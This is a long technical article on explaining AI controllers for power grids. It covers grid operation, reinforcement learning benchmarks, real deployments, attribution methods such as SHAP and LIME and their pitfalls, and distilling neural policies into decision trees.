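# Explainability methods for AI that controls power grids and energy systems

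## Grid control, learned controllers and the need for explanations

Explainability methods are techniques for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. In a power system, that output may be a forecast, an alarm or a control action, such as opening a line, charging a battery or cutting off a district to save the rest of the grid. Software that chooses control actions is called a controller, or agent, whether it recommends them to a person or carries them out itself. Engineers automated parts of grid control decades ago, using devices whose rules they wrote and can read. Newer controllers learn their behaviour from data or simulation, usually as neural networks, and nobody can tell the reason for an action by reading a network's parameters.

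Grid companies already use AI for forecasts, alarms and draft switching plans. Learned controllers that choose switching actions themselves have mostly run in simulators, so most evidence about explaining them comes from simulated grids.

### How a control room keeps a grid running

Generators feed power into a transmission grid at between 100,000 and 765,000 volts. Substations, the nodes of this network, hold the transformers that step the voltage down for local distribution grids. In most of Europe, a transmission system operator runs the high-voltage grid. In Texas, it is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit that serves more than 27 million customers and owns no lines. Control room operators must always keep generation matched to consumption, every line within its thermal limit, and voltage within a safe range (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing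 Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

A mismatch between generation and consumption changes the grid's frequency. When customers draw more power than generators supply, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency falls below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Generators and batteries respond automatically within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers. Operators treat this load shedding as a last resort.

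Thermal limits are a separate problem, because a grid can be in balance and still have an overloaded line. Power spreads over all available paths according to physics, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow on a line divided by its limit, and a line is overloaded when ρ is above 1. An overloaded line heats up, sags towards the ground and may have to be disconnected. Its flow then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and this cascade can end in a blackout.

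Operators therefore plan for failures that have not happened. N-1 security is the requirement that the grid keeps working after the loss of any single element. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts against a limit of 100, a loading of 0.6. If a storm takes out one line, the other carries about 120 megawatts and its loading rises to 1.2. The grid was within its limits before the storm, but it was not N-1 secure. If an operator acts in advance to prevent this overload, the grid's present measurements don't show the reason, so any explanation of the action has to mention the hypothetical outage.

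Grid operators can relieve congestion in several ways. In redispatch, the operator orders one power station to produce less and another to produce more, and pays for the disruption. In curtailment, it orders and pays wind and solar farms to produce less. Topology control redirects power flows without changing generators' output, by changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside substations. A substation usually has more than one busbar, the conductor to which these elements attach. Moving some of the elements to a second busbar splits the substation into two electrical nodes.

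Switching costs almost nothing compared with redispatch, though engineers still debate how often they can operate a switch before it wears. The difficulty is the number of choices. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that they built with grid operators, give the count of useful reconfigurations for a substation with two busbars:

N = 2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1

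The first term counts the ways to distribute the elements over two interchangeable busbars. The subtraction removes arrangements such as those that leave a generator or load on a busbar without any line. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 55 options, and on larger grids a single substation can have more than 65,000. Exact optimisation does not scale to this many options, so people mostly rely on experience to decide what to switch, and transmission operators make little use of topology control.

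How much time there is for a decision determines what an explanation can do for the people in the room.

| Time available | Task | Who or what acts | When people can use an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: isolating a short circuit | Relays and circuit breakers | Before installation, or after the event |
| Seconds | Frequency control | Generators and batteries, automatically | Before installation, or after the event |
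| Minutes | Dispatch and relief of overloaded lines | Operators with optimisation software | Before acting, if it is short |
| Hours to days | Commitment of power stations, planned outages | Planners with optimisation software | Before acting, with time to question it |

Most research on learned controllers for transmission grids concerns the third row.

### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The training is a loop. At step t the controller receives the state s_t, a list of numbers that describes the grid: flows, generation, consumption, which element sits on which busbar. It chooses an action a_t, for example moving a line to the second busbar of substation 4, or doing nothing. A simulator computes the resulting state s_{t+1} and a reward r_t, and the loop starts again. The rule that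 maps states to actions is the policy, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

In most recent work, the policy is a neural network. After each batch of experience, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The resulting policy may work very well, but it includes no explanation of its actions. Because training also takes into account rewards that come many steps later, the immediate effect of a switching action can look pointless or even harmful to someone who watches only the next five minutes.

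The reward is the only part of the design that people write by hand. Marchesini and colleagues use a weighted sum, R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost. The first term is a bonus for each step that the grid survives, the second rises with spare capacity on the lines and falls with overloads, and the third penalizes redispatch costs and energy losses. An engineer can learn from this formula what training encouraged, but not whether the policy learned to pursue each term in the intended proportion or why it took a particular action.

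### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

The field depends on simulation because nobody lets an untrained controller make mistakes on a live grid. The French transmission operator RTE develops Grid2Op, an open-source package that models a grid in five-minute steps, with realistic series of consumption and renewable generation. By default, a controller may change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait for a cooldown period before changing the same element again. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the episode ends in failure as soon as any load or generator is disconnected. Some versions include an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, to imitate storms or attacks.

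These rules cover only part of an operator's job. The simulator handles voltage control and balances generation with consumption, and the standard game does not require N-1 security. A perfect score would mean only that a controller can relieve overloads on a model grid.

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019, and they ran every year until 2023. The first used a standard test grid with 14 substations and the PyPowNet simulator, which Grid2Op replaced in later ones. Later editions grew to 36 and then 118 substations and added the opponent, batteries and a high share of renewables. The theme of the 2021 edition was trust. An agent could raise an alarm to call for a human operator, and it scored points if the alarm came in reasonable time before a failure and identified the correct area out of three. An attention budget limited how often agents could raise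 alarms.

Learned controllers did not always outperform simpler methods. In 2022 the second-placed team used brute-force search and conventional optimisation after its RL agents had failed to do better, and the third-placed agent tried a fixed list of 1,000 actions in simulation and chose the best. The winner that year combined a neural network with tree search, the look-ahead method used by the game-playing program AlphaZero. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper bound of 2^532 configurations for the competition grid. It also demonstrates an assistant for control rooms. When the grid leaves its safe state, the assistant searches for several switching plans that would restore it and checks them for N-1 security, and the human operator picks one.

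Scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best design choices they could find in one agent for the 14-substation grid. Without an opponent, it completed 94% of episodes and survived almost 97% of all steps. A second agent, trained for the version in which an opponent attacks lines, survived under 9% of steps and completed no episodes. Neither agent beat a greedy baseline, which takes the action that looks best for the next step. The second agent's low score may be due as much to the opponent as to the agent, since losing certain lines makes so small a grid almost inoperable. In the newest result on the same grid, from *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), an AlphaZero-style agent survived 98.43% of a 28-day horizon, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

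Three results from these experiments bear on explanation. Zetto and colleagues found that an agent learned fastest and most steadily when it received only line loadings; adding voltages, generation and the rest of the telemetry slowed it down. Fewer inputs also leave fewer possible causes of an action. The best reward they tested was a simple survival signal, which reached 7,937 of 8,064 steps, while a composite reward with several objectives reached 4,484. Van der Sar and colleagues' first agent used 28 distinct actions, but the agent that combined their design choices for the grid without attacks used only about seven. It may be possible to describe a policy with so few actions compactly, even if its network has many thousands of parameters.

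The neural network is also seldom the whole controller. Nearly all L2RPN agents since 2019 stay idle until some line's loading passes an activation threshold, often set between 0.95 and 0.99. Many then use the network to propose a handful of actions, simulate each one and carry out the one with the best result. Hand-written rules reconnect lines and restore the normal topology in quiet periods. If such an agent splits a substation, an explanation of the network alone would show only why that action was among the candidates. It would not show why the agent acted at that moment, which depends on the threshold, or why it chose that action over the others, which depends on the simulation.

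### What grid companies use today

Between late 2022 and early 2023, a working group of CIGRÉ, the international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants, including 58 system operators, from 26 countries. In *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, the group then selected five use cases based on maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Only congestion management leads directly to a control action, while the other four supply information.

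ERCOT's own list of AI applications from February 2025 has a similar emphasis. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a presentation by two ERCOT staff, lists two applications as in operation: detecting cybersecurity threats, and forecasting both the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can cut their use at short notice. It lists the detection of market anomalies and an AI search tool as under development. According to ERCOT's August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the forecasts reach two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. The white paper includes RL only among possible uses. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of AI in its operations partly to poor interpretability and explainability, along with other obstacles such as scattered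 data and a shortage of trained staff.

Newer deployments bring AI closer to controlling the grid but still keep a person in between. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications for grid connection. Its chief strategy officer ruled out going further for now, saying "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that suggests switching strategies. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions showed that simple strategies can cut line congestion by 10 to 20%, but it covered eight substations and was fast enough only for day-ahead planning.

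Chinese grid companies went further in 2026. In Hangzhou, a system named Guangqing drafts plans for moving load away from overloaded substations, with text and load analysis, and human dispatchers issue the orders. In the *Zhejiang Daily* report *An AI Dispatcher Comes to Hangzhou* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a shift leader says this saves at least half an hour compared with working out a plan by hand. The company also credits the system with an 18.2% rise in supply capability, without explaining how this was measured. In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, a dispatch agent has been on trial since February. It can propose several ways to reroute supply within a minute of a fault. In *Xiong'an Has a "Smart Power Steward"* (Li, 2026), a dispatcher explains that every instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a person, and that the system logs the whole sequence.

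Shenzhen's model comes closer to automatic control. It filters alarms, cutting the signals a dispatcher sees from 750 a day to fewer than 50, and reviews switching orders in seconds. This year it also became part of the automatic restoration of the city's 10-kilovolt network, where successful restorations take 1.5 minutes on average, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *Dispatch Model "Tianxuan-Lingxi" Completes a Year in Shenzhen* (2026). The article does not make clear how much of a restoration the model decides and how much conventional automation decides.

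Reinforcement learning has reached at least one control centre. The developers of a voltage controller installed a prototype at State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes and computes an action in under 20 milliseconds. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* evaluates the controller through numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These test whether its proposed settings are good on real data, but they do not show how it performs when running the grid unsupervised. Learned or optimised control is easier to introduce on small devices, where one error does little harm. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that electric cars can already feed power back to the grid at a charging station in Chengdu. Once the cars join a virtual power plant, a platform that pools many small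 devices, AI is to set when they charge and discharge, within limits on range and battery level that the owners choose.

The Chinese newspaper *Economic Information Daily* (2026), in *Summer Peak Brings "AI Dispatchers"*, reported that people in the industry expect AI to keep assisting and people to keep making the decisions. Explanations are therefore already useful. A person who has to confirm a plan without knowing the reasons for it can only trust it blindly or work it out again, and working it out again uses up the time the AI saved.

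### Who needs an explanation, and of what kind

An operator in the control room has seconds or minutes to act, so a useful explanation is short and about the grid: which line is in danger, what the action will do to it and what could go wrong. The climate scientist Chen Deliang made a similar request in *Economic Information Daily*, arguing that because dispatch concerns public safety, an AI should give its reasons, the location of the risks and the deciding factors along with its result. The Xiong'an agent does something similar by scoring its plans on the number of switches to operate, line loading, risk and compatibility with the protection settings. These scores let a dispatcher compare plans but don't show how the model produced the plans.

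An engineer who validates a controller before installation has weeks to do it, and cares more about how it behaves across thousands of decisions than about any single one. The engineer may need to know whether the policy depends on a sensor that often fails, or whether it does something odd when two lines are out for maintenance. Explanations used to find such faults can be long and technical.

An auditor has to establish what happened months later, perhaps after a blackout or a complaint from a market participant. The explanation therefore has to rest on an audit trail, the stored record of inputs, software versions, recommendations, approvals and actions. Many companies do not have one, and an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

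ERCOT's requirements reflect all three. Tirupati and Fu write that its applications must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. Their reasons are keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications, data retention and risk management. Only the first is about engineering in the narrow sense. ERCOT runs a market as well as a grid, and when its software sets a price or orders a plant to change its output, someone gains or loses money and may go to court. Reproducibility then matters as much as insight into the model, because a company that cannot reproduce a decision from the same inputs will have trouble defending it. Regulators also have their own demands, which differ between jurisdictions.

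For explanations, Tirupati and Fu adopt four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The system must give reasons for its decisions and processes (explanation), and the intended audience must have the expertise to understand them (meaningful). The reasons must correctly reflect how the system reached its decision (explanation accuracy), and the system must recognise when it lacks the data or confidence for a reliable result (knowledge limits). L2RPN's 2021 alarm was an early attempt to reward this last ability in a grid controller.

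The second and third principles conflict. A sentence that an operator can absorb in ten seconds leaves out nearly everything a neural network computed, while a complete account would help nobody in a control room. Researchers call the third property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Faithfulness is hard to judge from the explanation alone, because a false explanation can be as clear and plausible as a true one and may agree better with what the operator already believes.

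The two broad approaches to explanation are interpretable models and post-hoc methods. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its actual decision rule. The usual example is a small decision tree, with rules such as "if the loading of line 7 exceeds 0.95 and line 3 is in service, split substation 4." The explanation is faithful because the tree is the controller, but the tree must stay small enough to read. A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact, by a separate method, for a model that people cannot read. ERCOT's white paper covers many such methods. Some use only inputs and outputs, such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for another decision. Others trace signals back through the layers of a specific neural network. Post-hoc methods let a company keep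 its best-performing controller, but their explanations can be wrong. Distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complex one, falls between the two approaches. People can read the simple model, but it explains the original only to the extent that it imitates it accurately.

Neither approach shows whether the action was right. The tree's rule for line 7 is clear, but splitting substation 4 might still overload line 9. To check, an operator needs a power-flow solver, the deterministic software that computes voltages and flows from a model of the grid.

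## Scoring which measurements drove a decision

Feature attribution gives each model input a number for how much it contributed to one output. When a controller recommends cutting power to a district, the inputs are measurements such as voltages and line loadings, and the output is the score or probability its policy assigns to that action. An operator might see a short ranked list, with low voltage at one substation at the top and the loading of a nearby line below it. Attribution is a post-hoc method that researchers in power systems have tried mostly on simulated grids.

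### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to fairly divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so the Shapley value gives all three equal voting power.

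Attribution treats the measurements as the participants and the policy's output as the result. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the policy's output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in output when input i also becomes known. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are put in random order.

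Suppose a controller computes a load-shedding score from one voltage and one line loading. The score is 0.10 at baseline, when neither is known. It is 0.50 with only the voltage known, 0.30 with only the line loading known and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half:

| Order | Credit to voltage | Credit to line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
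| Line loading first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Alone, the voltage reading raises the score by 0.40 and the loading reading raises it by 0.20, for a total of 0.60. The other 0.20 appears only when the controller has both readings, and the formula splits it evenly between them.

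Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change. Two inputs that always make the same difference must get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference must get zero. The fourth condition, linearity, means that the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Linearity is useful when an operator asks why the controller chose one action over another, because subtracting the scores for "split substation 7" from those for "split substation 4" gives each measurement's share of the gap between the two actions.

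Beechey and colleagues also distinguish explaining an action from explaining its outcome. In their example, a vehicle follows a road sign and turns right, although the route to the left is equally long. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. Similarly, a grid controller may choose between two switching actions that would relieve a line equally well. The measurement that determined the choice gets a high score for the action, and an operator could mistake it for the reason the line recovered.

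### Approximations and other scoring methods

Evaluating every set of inputs is rarely practical, so most studies use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of approximations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two that researchers have applied to policies. KernelSHAP works with any model. It tries a sample of input sets, then fits a weighted linear regression to the results to get the scores. DeepSHAP works only with neural networks and carries contributions backwards through their layers, which is much faster.

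LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the policy near one state with a linear formula. It generates many altered copies of the state, computes the policy's output for each and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* (Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, 2026) uses the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between a copy and the original state and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula's coefficients are the scores. They can change with σ, and they need not add up to the change in output.

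Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. One backward pass through a neural network computes this for every input, so gradients take the least computation of any score. But they can be misleading when the output is near its limit. For example, if voltage has fallen so far that the load-shedding score is near its maximum, a further small drop barely changes that score. The gradient is then close to zero, even though low voltage is the reason for the action.

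Permutation importance describes a controller's general behaviour but doesn't explain any single decision. An engineer shuffles the values of one input across many recorded states and measures how much worse the controller performs. A large drop in performance means that the controller depends on that input.

Shapley values can show which inputs matter most overall and which drove a single decision. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP and gradients to a controller for industrial compressed air. It averages SHAP scores over many states to rank the inputs, plots each input's score against its value to check whether the relationship is physically plausible, and breaks down individual decisions for debugging.

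### Uses in grids, microgrids and buildings

In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, an early use of such scoring in power systems, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied DeepSHAP to find which grid variables most influenced an RL controller's emergency load shedding on a transmission grid. They presented the scores as raw numbers and did not check them against a physical simulation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a feature-importance method for an RL controller that takes corrective action on a grid model with 36 buses, or nodes.

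*XRL-LLM* (2026) extends the approach to voltage control and adds a simulation check. It uses a standard model of a 33-bus distribution grid fed from a single substation, where voltage drops along the network when demand is high. The controller can switch two capacitor banks, which raise the voltage nearby, and move two tap changers, which adjust transformer ratios. It receives 37 inputs, the 33 voltages and the states of the four devices, and chooses among nine actions, including doing nothing. In 50 simulated episodes, the controller reduced the number of buses with too low a voltage by 90.5%. KernelSHAP scores the inputs behind each action, and a language model turns the top three into a short text for the operator.

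Nejati Amiri and Guéniat simulated a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own, for a coastal village in India with solar panels, wind turbines and a battery. They used weather data from Cyclone Laila in 2010. Their RL controller decides each hour how fast to charge or discharge the battery and how to divide power among essential, business and agricultural users. Its 30 inputs are the values of six quantities in the current hour and each of the previous four.

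The study computed SHAP scores over 5,000 states and used LIME on three individual decisions. Surplus energy and renewable generation pushed the controller most strongly towards charging. LIME attributed the controller's decision to discharge at hour 94 mainly to high essential demand and a shortage of energy. Agricultural demand had little influence on the share of power that agricultural users received, a less intuitive result that an engineer might want to follow up. The study attributes this to their low priority.

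*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from summer 2024 from an office building with solar panels and a battery on the campus of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The controllers ran on the recorded data and never operated the battery. The team removed one input at a time and trained a new controller without it, rather than scoring the inputs of a finished controller. The table gives the resulting rewards for the study's two best learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, as profit in euros relative to the existing control system.

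| Inputs available in training | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 568 | 223 |
| Without battery state of charge | −294 | −368 |
| Without solar generation | 357 | 62 |
| Without electricity price | 31 | 310 |
| Without humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Without demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
| Without current demand | 591 | 436 |

Both algorithms lose money when the battery's charge level is removed from their inputs, as expected. The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing either humidity or the electricity price wipes out nearly all of A2C's profit but raises PPO's. Butt and colleagues give one figure for each combination of algorithm and removed measurement, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

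Retraining also differs from SHAP in that it measures whether a new controller could manage without an input, so it can't show with certainty how the original controller used that input. Current demand seems dispensable in the table, but the controllers without it still received the demand forecast for the next hour, which probably contains much of the same information.

Butt and colleagues rejected SHAP because they consider its scores unstable for RL, where policies depend on sequences of states and actions, but they did not test this. The objection is stronger for long-run results than for single actions, since a policy computes each action from the state it receives at that moment. Sampling is a more direct source of instability, because two KernelSHAP runs on the same state can use different sets of inputs and so produce different scores.

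### Measurements tied together by physics

The worked example assumed that someone knows what the policy would do without the line loading measurement. But a neural network needs a value for every input, so an attribution method has to fill in the missing ones. This is difficult in a grid because the measurements depend on each other. The power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out, and voltages along a feeder rise and fall together.

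Marginal sampling fills in missing inputs from other recorded states regardless of the known inputs, so it can create states that could never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence, and notes that the problem affects every method that shuffles inputs, including permutation importance. On a grid, sampling could produce two identical parallel lines, both in service, with loadings of 0.95 and 0.30. Training never included such a state, so the policy's output there may be arbitrary, but it still affects the score.

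Conditional sampling fills in only values that are compatible with the known ones. It avoids impossible states but can give credit to an input that the policy never uses. Suppose a policy reads only the meter on line A, and the policy's score rises from 0.10 to 0.90 when the loading is high. An identical line B always carries the same flow. Marginal sampling gives line A the full 0.80 and line B zero. Conditional sampling gives each line 0.40, because the flow on either line reveals the flow on the other.

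Both pairs of scores are mathematically correct. An engineer who wants to know what happens if meter B fails needs the marginal scores, because the policy ignores that meter. The conditional scores better suit someone who wants to know which grid condition goes with the action. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional sampling, but their framework also allows marginal sampling, so a bar chart of the scores is ambiguous unless it names the sampling method.

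Correlated inputs can also distort the ranking. If eight meters carried the same information as line A, conditional sampling would give each a score of 0.10. An unrelated input with a score of 0.20 would then rank first, although the eight together account for 0.80. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes in general terms how important inputs lose credit to their near-duplicates, while less important inputs without duplicates move up.

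In the microgrid study, one of the controller's six inputs is tied exactly to four others, because net energy equals renewable generation minus the three loads. KernelSHAP treats the inputs as separate, so it can create arithmetically impossible combinations, such as a large energy surplus with low generation and high demand. Net energy and generation both score highly for charging, but the scores can't show whether these are two reasons or one reason counted twice. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat do not discuss this problem.

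The same problem arises in particle physics, where inputs are also strongly correlated. *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026) reports that SHAP's assumption of independent inputs distorts the results.

One remedy is to group related inputs and score each group as one input. In a grid, all measurements from one substation could form a group. The operator would see that substation 12 mattered, without an arbitrary division of credit among its meters. *LightCPPgen* (2024), a study of peptide design, uses PartitionExplainer, a tool that divides credit among groups of related inputs first, so that a group's total stays stable however closely its members are related. Grouping by substation would still leave some overlap, because every line connects two substations and its flow appears in the measurements at both ends.

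Grouping also saves computation. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) grouped generators by location and left out combinations that the power network could not physically support. On a test network with 13 generators, the resulting Shapley values matched the full calculation to numerical precision. However, these values divided market value among generators, and the shortcut's physical assumptions would need testing again before anyone used it on a neural network's inputs.

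### The baseline and the computing time

Shapley values explain the difference between the current output and a baseline, usually the policy's average output over a set of background states, so the scores depend on the background chosen. Suppose the load-shedding score in the worked example is still 0.90, but the background consists of evening peaks, when voltage is always low. The baseline rises to 0.70. Knowing the voltage alone might then raise the score only to 0.72, and knowing the line loading alone to 0.86. The Shapley value of voltage falls from 0.50 to 0.03 and that of loading from 0.30 to 0.17. Loading therefore replaces voltage as the main reason for the decision when the comparison is with other evenings instead of an average day.

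The background states should match the question. If an operator asks why a controller is acting now, the explanation should compare the current state with recent states in which the controller stayed idle. *XRL-LLM* instead uses 50 states generated by a controller that acts at random, condensed to 15 typical ones. Its scores explain how the current state differs from those of a badly run grid, a comparison an operator would not normally make.

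Computing time is the other practical limit. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs, so the microgrid controller's 30 inputs give about a billion sets and the voltage controller's 37 give about 137 billion. *XRL-LLM* draws 80 samples per explanation instead. The SHAP calculations, text generation and evaluation together took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. If that covers the study's 30 main scenarios, each took 20 to 30 seconds, which is acceptable for a decision that can wait a few minutes but far too slow for frequency control.

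A second neural network can learn to produce the scores for a state directly, in a single pass. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. On a version with eight inputs, where exact values were available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error just under 0.01 would still mean a score is typically off by almost 0.1, which is a lot when the scores divide up a probability.

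Training also converged for a version with 36 inputs, about as many as the voltage controller has, but no one can compute the exact values at that size to check the result. Beechey and Şimşek found that a variant of the method halved the training time. They did not test it on a grid, and they name continuous measurements as an open difficulty because recorded states cover only a small part of what is possible. This difficulty applies to grids, where voltages and line loadings are continuous. The scoring network also needs retraining whenever the controller changes.

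### Testing the scores against the controller

The fact that Shapley values add up to the change in output does not guarantee that they are faithful, although *XRL-LLM* treats it as a guarantee. For the parallel lines, 0.80 and 0 add up to the same total as 0.40 and 0.40. The study's simulation check is better evidence of faithfulness. For a voltage with a high score, it adjusts the load at that bus to bring the voltage closer to normal, solves the power flow again and gives the controller the new state. All 33 voltages change together, as they would on a real feeder. If the controller now chooses a different action, the score counts as faithful.

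The controller changed its action in 65% of cases for inputs that SHAP ranked highly, compared with 53% for LIME and 46% for gradients. Faithfulness was lowest under light load, at 0.52, and rose to 0.81 under the heaviest load. However, the study's comparison of the three methods gives 0.74 for SHAP under the heaviest load, and the difference is unexplained.

The comparison gives some support to SHAP, since the bus it picked mattered more often than the buses the other methods picked. But the study reports no results for buses chosen at random, which would show how much of the 65% is due to SHAP. On a single feeder, reducing the load at one bus also raises the voltage at its neighbours, so the controller may be reacting to any of them. The score may also be higher under heavy load because voltages are then further from normal, so the test makes a larger change to the grid and is more likely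 to alter the action whichever bus it starts from.

The microgrid study has no such test. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat take the broad agreement between SHAP and LIME as a sign that the explanations are robust. This agreement is weak evidence, because both methods alter inputs while ignoring how those inputs are related, so both can make the same mistake.

Even an accurate score does not show what would have changed the decision. An operator who sees a score of 0.50 for voltage cannot tell whether a voltage rise of 1% or 5% would make the controller hold back, or whether any realistic rise would. Finding out requires a counterfactual explanation, which means running the controller on altered states.

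### Tasks and users that attribution suits

Attribution is most useful to engineers who validate a controller, because they can score thousands of decisions and look for inputs that matter more or less than they should. For example, if a battery controller relies heavily on humidity, an engineer can investigate whether humidity stands in for sunshine or whether the controller has learned a coincidence in one summer's data. Attribution also helps with models that only make predictions. In *Explainable machine learning*, Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos applied SHAP to neural networks that estimate frequency stability in different parts of a grid. Conventional analysis of this stability has become less reliable as more generation connects through power electronics.

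Attribution helps operators most when the current measurements show the cause of an action and there are minutes to review it, as in voltage control and battery dispatch. If the scores highlight three low voltages, an operator can tell which part of the feeder to look at, but not what the action will do. Emergency load shedding leaves no time to read the scores beforehand, so they are useful mainly in the review afterwards.

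Attribution scores are poorly suited to explaining preventive actions for N-1 security, because they can only divide credit among the inputs that the controller received. If those inputs describe only the present grid, the scores will highlight ordinary flows on healthy lines rather than the outage that the action guards against. Some topology agents use a neural network to propose actions and then choose among them by simulation. Scores for the network explain only the shortlist, not the final choice.

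An auditor can use attribution scores to decide which measurements to examine more closely. The audit trail must also include the background data, the sampling method and the random seed so that the scores can be reproduced. Without these, two experts could analyse the same load-shedding decision, calculate correctly and still identify different main causes.

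## Turning a neural controller into readable rules

A decision tree shows the rule that turns measurements into an action, whereas attribution scores only rank the measurements by importance. Each internal node of the tree compares a measurement with a threshold, and each leaf, where a branch ends, gives an action. In distillation, an algorithm fits a tree (the student) to example decisions from a neural controller (the teacher).

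A company can replace the network with the tree, or keep the network in control and use the tree to explain it. Any difference between their actions makes the tree false as an explanation, but does no harm in a replacement as long as the tree's action works. Both uses have a large literature. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 34 works that fit a readable substitute to a trained policy, half of them with decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly.

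### How distillation works

For a grid controller, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the neural teacher in a simulator.
2. Run the teacher and record the state of the grid and the teacher's action. Most records should come from stressed states, because in quiet hours the right action is nearly always to do nothing.
3. Fit a decision tree to the records. At each node, the fitting algorithm picks the measurement and threshold that best separate the recorded actions, and it stops at a size limit.
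4. Let the tree control the simulated grid in episodes kept out of training, and compare its results with the teacher's.

Engineers call the last step a closed-loop test because the tree's actions affect the states it faces later. A tree may reproduce 95% of the recorded decisions and still fail this test. One early mistake can take the grid into a state that the teacher never reached, for which the tree has no training examples.

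Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this problem with VIPER, a method that collects examples in rounds. In the first round, the teacher is in control. In each later round, the newest tree is in control, the teacher labels every state the tree reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and the algorithm fits another tree to all the examples so far. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree.

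VIPER also concentrates on states where a mistake is expensive. It gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the future reward if the teacher stays in control from state s. Q(s, a) is the future reward if the controller takes action a now and the teacher takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in state s. Suppose it is 5 in a quiet hour, when a bad action wastes a little energy, and 500 when a line is near its limit and a bad action causes a blackout. VIPER then draws the stressed state 100 times as often as the quiet one when it fits the tree.

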